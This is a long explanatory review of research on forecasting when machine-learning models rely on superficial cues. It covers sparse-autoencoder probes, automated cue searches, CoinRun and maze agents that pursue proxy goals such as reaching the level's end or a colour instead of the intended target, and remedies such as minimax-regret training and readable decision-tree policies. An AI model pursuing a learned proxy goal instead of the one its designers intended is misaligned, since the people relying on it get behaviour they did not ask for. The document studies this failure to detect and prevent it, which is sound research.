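score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy of the biased classifier) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − accuracy of the biased classifier)

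If the biased classifier were right 60% of the time and the balanced one 90%, a score of 0.1 would mean 63% accuracy. Scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.066 across four pairs of professions and three ways of building the autoencoder. The lowest scores came from combining several similar autoencoders. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that this produced more than 20 near-copies of the gender features, so the classifier could still use any that remained. Even a named cue may be hard to remove if the model represents it in many places.

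### When the relevant feature fails

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features explain why classifiers fail on new data. They trained probes on activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B and tested them on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. Probes that used sparse-autoencoder features often did worse on these tasks than logistic regression on the raw activations.

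They examined three tasks where the feature-based probes did badly. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the new data were French translations. For each task, they took the eight features that best separated the two classes and had a language model describe each one. They then told a second language model, o1, what kind of shift to expect and had it rank the features by relevance. For the living-room task, o1 ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature for the materials of scientific experiments last.

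If the low-ranked features were harmful cues, a probe with only the top feature should do better on new data than one with all eight. The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Dropping the other seven features raised AUC on new data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. These gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC from familiar to new data. The paper's account of the remaining task is inconsistent.

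Most of the failure on the living-room task came from the feature o1 ranked first. That feature alone scored 0.99 on familiar data but 0.64 on the French sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Removing cues could not have fixed this, because none of the probe's features detected mentions of living rooms in French.

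The English phrase is arguably a cue itself, since it merely correlates with the idea of a living room in English text. But nobody could tell that from the description "mentions of living rooms." Someone could have found out beforehand by trying the feature on French text, though that is almost the same as running the test.

Descriptions can also be wrong. The best feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who pruned features by their descriptions would probably have removed it.

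The features did reveal one cue that nobody had named. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Logistic regression could have revealed the same cue. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran a logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million words and word fragments from other texts, it responded most strongly to punctuation. An auditor can therefore look for unnamed cues by checking what a simple classifier responds to, without training an autoencoder.

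### Automatic searches for cues

Other methods automate more of the search, but each needs something an auditor may not have. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs labelled data from both the familiar source and a different one. It masks the words of a familiar text one at a time, starting with the least important, until the model changes its answer. The words left just before the change become a candidate cue. For example, a model might call a review negative based only on the words "don't like".

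The program then looks at every text that contains those words. It reports a shortcut if the model usually gives the associated answer on the new data, that answer is usually right on familiar data, and the model does worse on new texts with those words than on the new data as a whole.

Haraguchi and colleagues applied this to a RoBERTa model, with MNLI as the familiar data and ANLI as the new data. The program found the already known link between negation and contradiction. The model answered "contradiction" for 80% of the ANLI items whose hypothesis contained "never". On MNLI, 99% of its "contradiction" answers to such items were correct. The program also found a previously unreported link between "soon" and the neutral label.

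The program uses the model's answers on the new data and the correct labels, so it diagnoses a failure that has already happened. The masking step needs only familiar data, so its list of candidate words could be the start of a forecast, but the list would not show which words will cause errors. The program also cannot find cues such as word overlap, which do not consist of particular words. In sentiment analysis, it flagged "excellent" and "worst" even though those words are relevant to the task, probably because many neutral reviews in the new data mixed praise with complaints.

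*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for cues without anyone having to label them, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples that the model did not train on. It compares examples from different classes to which the model gives the same answer. Suppose a model calls two birds on water waterbirds, and one of them is really a land bird. The method searches the model's final representation for a few directions that are enough by themselves to produce that answer for both. It then retrains the last layer so that those directions no longer help to predict the label.

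On the combination of label and cue where the model does worst, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and from 22.0% to 75.0% on chest X-rays. The best competing method reached 90.3% and 72.7% with the same held-out data.

The held-out data has to include examples that expose the cue. When Zheng and colleagues used the training images of birds instead, the method barely helped, because the model already classified most of them correctly. Someone with suitable held-out examples could also look directly at the model's mistakes. The directions have no names, so a person cannot tell from them that the problem is water. Randomly chosen directions also improved accuracy somewhat, which suggests that part of the gain does not depend on finding the cue.

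*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs only the probabilities that a classifier outputs. A language model writes a description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier assigns a probability that the picture belongs to a chosen class. The language model then revises the description to raise that probability, for up to 1,000 rounds. At 15 seconds per round on two high-end processors, this can take about four hours per class. To find cues, another model describes the pictures that scored well, and the program identifies the most common descriptions.

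On the Waterbirds dataset, the search started from "a picture of a bird" and found "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for land birds. A classifier of everyday objects often labeled pictures of water, waves and sea animals as "snorkel". A person still has to decide whether water is a cue or part of the object.

This method comes closer to a forecast than the other two because the auditor needs no new data. The search does test the model on generated pictures outside its training distribution, but the auditor could still use the results to predict errors on real photographs, such as mistaking land birds over water for waterbirds.

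Carnemolla and colleagues did not score such predictions. They used the descriptions to sort the training images into groups and retrained the classifier to do well on every group, a step that does require the training data. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, compared with 89.9% when the true groups were known. As with the overlap rule, knowing the cue would have predicted the kind of mistake but not how often the classifier would make it, since the original classifier was right on most images even in its worst group.

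The search also works poorly for cues that are hard to put into words. It had trouble with howler monkeys, whose photographs often show dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes, because changing the description hardly affected the classifier's output. A blurred background, which the heatmaps and concept scores failed to detect, might be just as hard to find with this search.

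## CoinRun: agents that run to the end of the level and miss the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents can play levels they have never seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin.

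A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. Training on more levels narrows this gap, but every new level also has its coin at the far right. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level always earn the same reward, so even an agent with a perfect score on new levels could have learned to do either.

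### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles.

An agent can also miss the coin because it dies on the way. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted two outcomes separately. If the agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end, they called it a capability failure. If it missed the coin but reached the end, they called it goal misgeneralization. They measured capability failures on levels like those in training and goal misgeneralization on levels with a randomly placed coin. An agent that died in a level with a moved coin therefore appears in neither count. (In a talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrated capability failure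 with a different change, altering the contrast of the images that the agent receives.)

They also trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in a larger share of the training levels for each one. Agents ran past the coin much less often when the share was just 2%, and larger shares reduced this further. The effect at 2% is surprising because an agent that always ran to the end and never touched a misplaced coin would still earn 98% of what a perfect agent earns.

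An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed it less often than this baseline implied. Some of them may have responded to the coin slightly, although they usually ran past it.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained ten agents, tested each on 1,000 episodes, and averaged the results. The agents typically ignored the coin when it was in the middle of the level. Making the coin invisible hardly changed their reward, so they had probably picked up almost all of their coins by accident.

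Shah and colleagues also varied how far from the end the coin could be in training. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find the coin anywhere in the level. Its position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length, so there were only three possible positions in training, and about two-thirds of the training levels had a coin short of the end. Those levels distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end. They were much more common than the 2% in the other experiment, but their coins covered a much smaller part of the level. The agents could have earned full reward in training by learning to run most of the way before looking for the coin.

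### Why counting coins is a poor measure

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the way Langosco and colleagues had and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that the agent usually went for the coin.

Their baseline was an untrained, fixed rule that ignored the screen and chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels because an agent that keeps moving right will often run into the coin.

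The difference of 3.63 points is too large to be chance with this many levels, but it does not necessarily measure how much the agent pursued the coin. The baseline runs into monsters and lava, while the trained agent avoids them and so survives long enough to pass more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could explain the whole difference. They also show a level in which the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent.

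The invisible coin is a better baseline because it compares the agent with itself, which keeps skill constant. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores look quite different from Langosco and colleagues' because the two groups used different baselines.

They also present ACE, a method that searches for alternative goals. It compares training images, labelled by whether they earned a reward, with unlabelled images from 50 new levels, and produces two reward functions that both fit the training data. One corresponded to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin. A person could tell which was right from one typical image for each. An agent then trained on the chosen function got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for one that maximised the average of both functions.

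ACE handles part of the forecasting task by listing possible goals without anyone naming a cue. But it does not predict which of them ordinary training will produce, and it needs images from levels where the goals call for different behavior. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes it hard for others to test on tasks with less obvious alternatives.

### Moving right or reaching the wall

In training, the coin always lay next to a wall at the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin could be trying to reach this wall or to move as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues tested these possibilities using the two parts of their agent. The *actor* chooses the actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow, which helps train the actor.

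Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

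The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxy goals, although they share most of their network. Someone who used the critic to predict the agent's goal would have correctly ruled out the coin but wrongly named the wall. The ordinary test of moving the coin would not have exposed this mistake, because the agent ends up in the same place whether its goal is to reach the wall or to move right.

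Langosco and colleagues generally expect that a proxy an agent learns must correlate with the intended goal in training, and will tend to be easier to learn, either because it uses simpler features or because it provides feedback more often. Moving right fits this description well, but so does the wall, and Langosco and colleagues stress that an agent won't necessarily learn a proxy just because one exists. Their account lets us list candidate proxies beforehand, but not predict which one the agent will learn or how often it will miss the coin. Brown and Young have since tried to make numerical predictions of this kind for agents in mazes.

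Forecasting from the agent's score on familiar levels instead would have worked badly, because the agent nearly always got the coin on those levels and would have been expected to keep doing so.

### Reading the features of a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined the inside of a CoinRun agent in detail in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), before anyone had reported these failures. Their network saw one small image at a time, had no memory and trained for about 2 billion time steps. It failed only about one level in 200.

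The researchers used *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer contributes to an output, in this case the critic's estimate of the agent's chance of getting the coin. They combined the layer's channels into a few features and labelled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws, enemies or walls. Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it.

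Hilton and colleagues could usually use these features to explain an agent's failure after it had happened. In one level, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw from view, and the agent, which could not remember the buzzsaw, jumped into it. They also found errors in the critic that had not affected the agent's behaviour. In one case, the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, which briefly raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%.

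Their edits to the network come closer to forecasts. If a feature really is how the network detects buzzsaws, then removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other abilities alone. Hilton and colleagues changed the weights so that later layers could no longer use the feature, and did the same for the feature that detects enemies moving left. They ran 10,000 levels for each version and recorded the percentage of levels that it failed, by cause:

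| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had the expected effects. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also led to more collisions with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The last row shows that the agent could still partly detect buzzsaws after the first edit, so the network must have another way of doing so. These results are good evidence on the second of the four questions, whether a particular model relies on a feature. But they come from edited networks playing familiar levels, whereas the unedited network missed the coin on unfamiliar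 ones.

Hilton and colleagues noticed the ambiguity behind the later failure. They pointed out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The result would be about the same on ordinary levels. They mentioned this to explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign, and did not predict or test what the agents would do if the coin were moved away from the wall.

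Later, the group that had moved the coin ran this published network on its own levels. The network ignored the coin and ran to the end, unless it happened to hit the coin on the way. Those levels also lacked two small squares that show the agent's speed in the original game, so the coin's position was not the only change. Still, anyone who had inferred from the positive attributions that the agent was pursuing coins would probably have been wrong.

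One reason is that the attributions explain the critic's estimate, and the critic does not choose the actions. Another is that moving right is a habit that an agent can follow without detecting anything in the image. A complete list of the objects a network recognises could therefore leave out the agent's goal.

Hilton and colleagues also tested whether more varied training leads to more interpretable features. They trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features were interpretable. Networks trained on 100 levels completed 62% to 64% of new levels, and the researchers rated between 4% and 53% of their features interpretable. Networks trained on 100,000 levels completed 99% of new levels, and the researchers rated between 70% and 96% of their features interpretable. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call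 the link between variety and interpretability "highly unproven". Even if the link holds, interpretable features seem to be a sign of competence on new layouts, and the agent that ran past the coin was competent on new layouts and had many interpretable features.

### Does the agent represent the coin at all?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could recognise that something was wrong. They let it ask for help from a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins. In one set of tests, it asked when it was unsure which action to take. In another, it asked when a separate program flagged the image, or the agent's internal representation of it, as unusual compared with training.

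Asking for help improved the agent's results, but only because help was useful whenever it came. When the agent asked because it was uncertain which action to take, it mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments worked better than this, and about as well as asking when the image or the internal representation looked unusual. The agent's uncertainty about its actions would therefore have been a poor early warning of the failure.

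To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained another system, directly on levels with misplaced coins, to decide when the agent should request help. When this system received the raw image, it requested help 11.4% of the time if a coin was present and never if there was none. When it received the agent's internal representation instead, it requested help 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. It had learned to request help near ledges, where the second agent's help was often useful. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation does not seem to contain information about the coin.

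That evidence is indirect, since a system that does well by detecting ledges gains less from detecting coins. The conclusion also seems to conflict with the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found, but that feature came from the third of five convolutional layers, while Trinh and colleagues took the agent's internal representation from its second-to-last layer. A network might detect the coin in an earlier layer and lose that information before it chooses an action. The two groups also examined different networks, so the difference in their results could have other causes.

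If the agent's later layers do not represent the coin, a forecaster could in principle have discovered this before anyone moved the coin. An ordinary probe would not be enough, because the coin and the wall appear together in familiar levels, and a probe trained to find the coin might detect the wall instead. Erasing the coin from familiar images avoids this problem. Comparing the critic's estimates with and without a coin was a test of this kind, and it correctly suggested that the coin did not matter. A level without a coin is technically off-distribution, but the test does not require guessing where the coin might move. However, it cannot show what the agent pursues instead of the coin.

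### Searching for levels instead of cues

A small share of levels with randomly placed coins was enough to change the agent's behaviour, so it may be easier to find such levels and train on them than to predict which goal an agent will learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose doing this with *minimax regret*. An agent's *regret* in a level is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. During training, an adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce it.

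In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points. An agent that always runs to the end of the level gets the coin in an ordinary level, so its regret is zero. In a level where it jumps over the coin, it earns nothing and its regret is 10. An adversary that chooses levels with high regret would keep choosing levels like this until the agent learned to go for the coin, even if they were so rare that they barely lowered the average reward.

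The same reasoning limits how much the agent can lose after training. An agent that played every level perfectly would have no regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the agent loses at most ε on average even on the worst mixture of levels, and the mixture it meets after training can't be worse than that. This holds for any proxy goal, whether or not anyone has thought of it, provided that the agent can observe everything relevant about a level and the adversary can choose from all the levels that might occur later.

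Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds, not on CoinRun. In these worlds, a mouse looks for cheese or collects keys to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the source of the training levels. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the proxy goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the tasks, or 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every task.

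They tested one adversary that stores and replays levels with high regret, and another that also edits those levels to make similar ones. In the task where the cheese is usually in a corner, both prevented the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The adversary that edits levels did best when it could calculate the highest possible reward exactly. It then worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

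Calculating the highest possible reward exactly requires a program that can solve each level, which is rarely available. The practical alternative is to use the highest reward the agent has earned in that level, but this underestimates the regret if the agent has never done well there. In the keys-and-chests task, agents rarely earn a high reward by chance in distinguishing levels, and the adversary that edits levels did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. CoinRun might be easier, since an agent that runs to the right gets many misplaced coins by accident.

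The method requires someone to be able to generate levels that expose the proxy goal, though nobody needs to know what that goal is. If no distinguishing levels appeared at the start, the adversary succeeded only when its edits could create some. The original CoinRun program always puts the coin at the far right, so an adversary that could only choose among its levels would never find a misplaced coin. Someone would first have to change the program so that the coin's position could vary. They could do this without suspecting the coin in particular, by letting many features vary and leaving the adversary to find which ones matter, but the coin's position would have to be among them.

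The reward also has to be correct in the levels that the adversary finds. This is easy in CoinRun, because the coin earns the same reward wherever it is. If the designers had given the reward for touching the end wall, an agent that ran past a misplaced coin would have had zero regret, and nothing would have led the adversary to choose that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice rewards may be wrong in these rare cases, which designers are least likely to have thought about.

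## Maze agents: goals tied to a colour channel or a corner

The group that moved the coin in CoinRun also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in randomly generated mazes. When they replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent generally went to the gem. It seemed to have learned to pursue a colour rather than a shape, perhaps because an image contains colours directly, while an agent has to learn to recognise shapes.

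In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked for the cause and first found a flaw in the test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent may often have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

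They built a simpler version in which every maze is 5 × 5 squares and has no dead ends, and the objects have pure colours and stay visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. As before, the first agent they trained preferred the gem.

### What the agent receives

An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest possible value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue one. On a black background, an agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and each method earns the same reward in training. This is how the objects appear in the two channels:

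| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

An agent that uses only the green channel cannot detect a red line, so given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it should go to the gem. This would look like a preference for colour. If the options are a green line and a yellow gem, the line is identical to the training goal in the green channel, so the same agent may well choose it. This would look like a preference for shape.

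Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels and recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. Trained agents needed four steps on average and an agent moving at random needed 96, so the number of steps shows whether an agent is still competent.

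An agent on its way to one object may step on the other by accident. When the researchers paired a yellow line with an invisible object, the agent hit the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore treat an agent that reaches one object first in 80% of levels as fully preferring that object.

On the original textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most stayed competent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the results differed because the textures are not equally bright in all colour channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

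They also gave these new agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, though many had no strong preference and had probably learned to use both channels. An agent's choice between the two lines explained slightly more than half of the variation among agents in the choice between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). Performance in training could have explained very little of it, since all the agents had learned the task.

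This is good evidence about which cue a particular agent relies on, the second of the four questions. But it uses one off-distribution test to explain another, so it is not a forecast. To make a forecast, someone could blank out one colour channel in ordinary training mazes, check whether the agent still finds the yellow line, and use the result to predict whether it will choose the gem or the red line.

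Colour channels do not fully explain the agents' preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape too. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks the same, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Only about half did, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. In other tests, these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook the lines for walls. Yellow lines also appear in the green channel, which may have had a similar effect.

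### The same training, a different goal

The agents in each batch had the same training procedure, so the random seed alone determined which object an agent pursued. As with the 100 fine-tunings of BERT, some results held for nearly every seed and others varied widely. On textured backgrounds, the training procedure was enough to predict that an agent would probably choose the gem over a red line, but predicting whether it would choose the gem over a green line required examining that agent.

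Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. A few agents behaved unlike almost all the others. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines visible in a single channel.

The researchers searched thousands of measurements for anything unusual, so they were likely to find some outliers. But each measurement covers 1,000 levels, so a strong preference is unlikely to be due to chance. If one agent in 512 has some unusual goal, a batch of 100 will contain no such agent about 82% of the time. Testing a batch can therefore show how agents typically behave but miss unusual behaviour in the one agent that someone later uses.

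### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences without testing that agent. They trained 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many agents then trained on a second goal, and some mazes also contained an object that gave no reward. Afterwards, each agent played 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs of objects. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that had never been goals.

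In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on red crosses mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mostly pursued red objects. Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on crosses still pursued blue objects and diamonds.

Brown and Young's model gives every object a value, which is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape. The higher an object's value, the more likely the agent is to reach it. Training on a goal *g* changes the value *V* of any object *x* roughly as follows:

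new *V*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) + (*L* − *V*(*g*)) × *s*(*x*, *g*) / *s*(*g*, *g*)

Here *L* is the value that a goal reaches by the end of training, and *s* measures how similar two objects are to the network. If the agent already values the goal highly, perhaps because an earlier goal had the same colour, *L* − *V*(*g*) is small, so its values change little and it may learn hardly anything about the new goal's shape.

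The fitted numbers imply that an agent trained only on red crosses assigns a value of 1.43 to a red cross, 0.57 to a blue cross and −0.94 to a red diamond. In a maze with a blue cross and a red diamond, it should reach the cross first in 56% of episodes, the diamond first in 12% and neither in 32%.

The model uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all agents. With near-ties excluded, its predictions of which object an agent would reach more often were correct in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither. A version based only on the last training stage was correct in 77.3% and 71.7% of cases, respectively.

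Those scores include the agents used to fit the model. On training histories that Brown and Young had held out, the average error was 0.153, close to the 0.151 for the full data. The version with only the last stage had an error of 0.207, and treating all three outcomes as equally likely gave 0.368. The model therefore predicts the behaviour of new agents better than simply assuming that an agent pursues its latest goal. However, Brown and Young trained only one agent per history, so it is unclear how much a different seed would change the results.

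### Cheese or corner

In another maze from the group that moved the coin, the proxy goal was the top-right corner. The agent had to find cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at that corner during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the design to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who suggested in 2019 that a navigation task like this might produce goal misgeneralization, so the proxy had been identified before anyone trained the agent.

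*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found that when the cheese was away from the top-right corner, the trained agent went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Identifying the corner as a proxy for the cheese had correctly predicted one of the agent's two goals, but not when the agent would pursue it.

To predict this, Mini and colleagues used about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of one of two outcomes, to three features:

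- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three features was larger. On mazes left out of the fitting, the regression was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese. Most of this improvement came from including the distance between the cheese and the corner where it was usually placed. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without that feature, but by less than one percentage point when either of the other two was dropped.

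The regression predicts behaviour in unseen mazes, but only after it has been fitted to thousands of tests of the same network in other unfamiliar mazes. The features had mostly similar effects in networks trained with the cheese in smaller or larger regions, although Mini and colleagues fitted a new regression to each network. A stricter test would use one network's regression to predict another's choices.

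The researchers also examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to positions in the maze. By eye, they found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To check whether the agent uses these channels to locate the cheese, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. If the channels contain only the cheese's location, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

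Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels evidently affect decisions through the cheese's location, but they also contain other information. The difference was smaller for the average change in move probabilities across all squares (1.26% versus 0.88%).

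When Mini and colleagues set a single value in one of the 11 channels to a high number, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

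They also recorded how the layer's values changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent largely ignore the cheese, as if it were hidden. Adding the change a second time did not affect how often the agent went for the cheese. If the change measured how strongly the agent wanted cheese, adding it again would be expected to make the agent go there more often.

These experiments explain how the network finds cheese and predict the effects of some edits, but they do not predict whether the unedited agent will choose the cheese or the corner in a new maze. The channels might still have been useful before anyone moved the cheese far from the corner, because they could have shown that the network tracks cheese as well as heading for the corner.

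### Policies that people can read

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need to decipher a network by training an agent that chooses its actions with a decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, ending in an action. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but that tree may behave differently from the network. The paper's method, SYMPOL, trains the tree itself by reinforcement learning. The agent acts on strict yes-or-no answers, while the training algorithm treats them as gradual so that it can calculate which small changes to the tree would help.

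Marton and colleagues tested their tree-based agent on DistShift, a small grid world where the goal stayed in the top-right corner and the lava never moved during training. The agent solved the task, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, ignoring the goal's position. As the tree suggested, the agent got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. After they retrained it with both in random places, the new tree included a check for the goal, and the agent solved the changed mazes.

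Reading the first tree gave a real forecast, since it required no off-distribution tests. The forecast was fairly easy, though, because DistShift is designed to expose this kind of failure. Marton and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a clearer proxy in the video game Pong. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball.

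A readable tree costs little on some tasks and a lot on others. These are average rewards over 25 test episodes, and higher is better:

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −80 | −72 |
| Pendulum (swinging up a pendulum) | −323 | −191 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | −57 | 241 |
| DistShift | 0.939 | 0.951 |
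| LavaGap, larger version (crossing lava) | 0.953 | 0.760 |

On the control tasks, the trees averaged about 50 nodes, including both questions and actions, so a person can read one with some patience. Larger problems are harder. Marton (2026) explains in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that trees deeper than ten levels are difficult to train, because every question needs memory for every input feature and the number of questions grows exponentially with depth. Training can also be unstable, because changing a question near the top can make the questions below it useless.

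Marton considers images and text a poor fit for the current method. In DistShift, the tree tests for objects in nearby squares, such as lava ahead. The agents that looked for a yellow line received 64 × 64 pixels in three channels, or 12,288 numbers. A tree trained on those numbers could in principle show that an agent used only the green channel, but each test would involve a single pixel, and the line could be almost anywhere in the maze.

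## Parenthesis classifiers: predicting a model's rule from its internals

People can read a small decision tree's rule directly, but most models are neural networks, and people have to infer a network's rule from indirect signs. Li and colleagues tested whether such signs can predict which rule a network will follow on new inputs. They trained hundreds of small networks on a task that either of two rules could solve, and based each prediction on the network's internals on familiar inputs.

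### Two rules that agree in training

The task is to label a string of opening and closing parentheses as true or false. In a string of length *n*, let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first *j* symbols. A model could learn either of these rules:

- **Equal count:** the string is true if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
- **Nesting:** the string is true if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) and also *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) at every position *j*, so that no parenthesis closes before one has opened.

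| String | Equal count | Nesting | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | true | true | training, labelled true |
| `())))(` | false | false | training, labelled false |
| `())(()` | true | false | new strings only |

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a model can get a perfect score with either rule. The 1,000 new strings are all distinguishing cases. Li and colleagues treat nesting as the correct rule, which makes equal counts the superficial cue. A model's *nesting score* is the share of new strings it labels false. The score is 100% for a model that follows the nesting rule and 0% for one that follows the equal-count rule.

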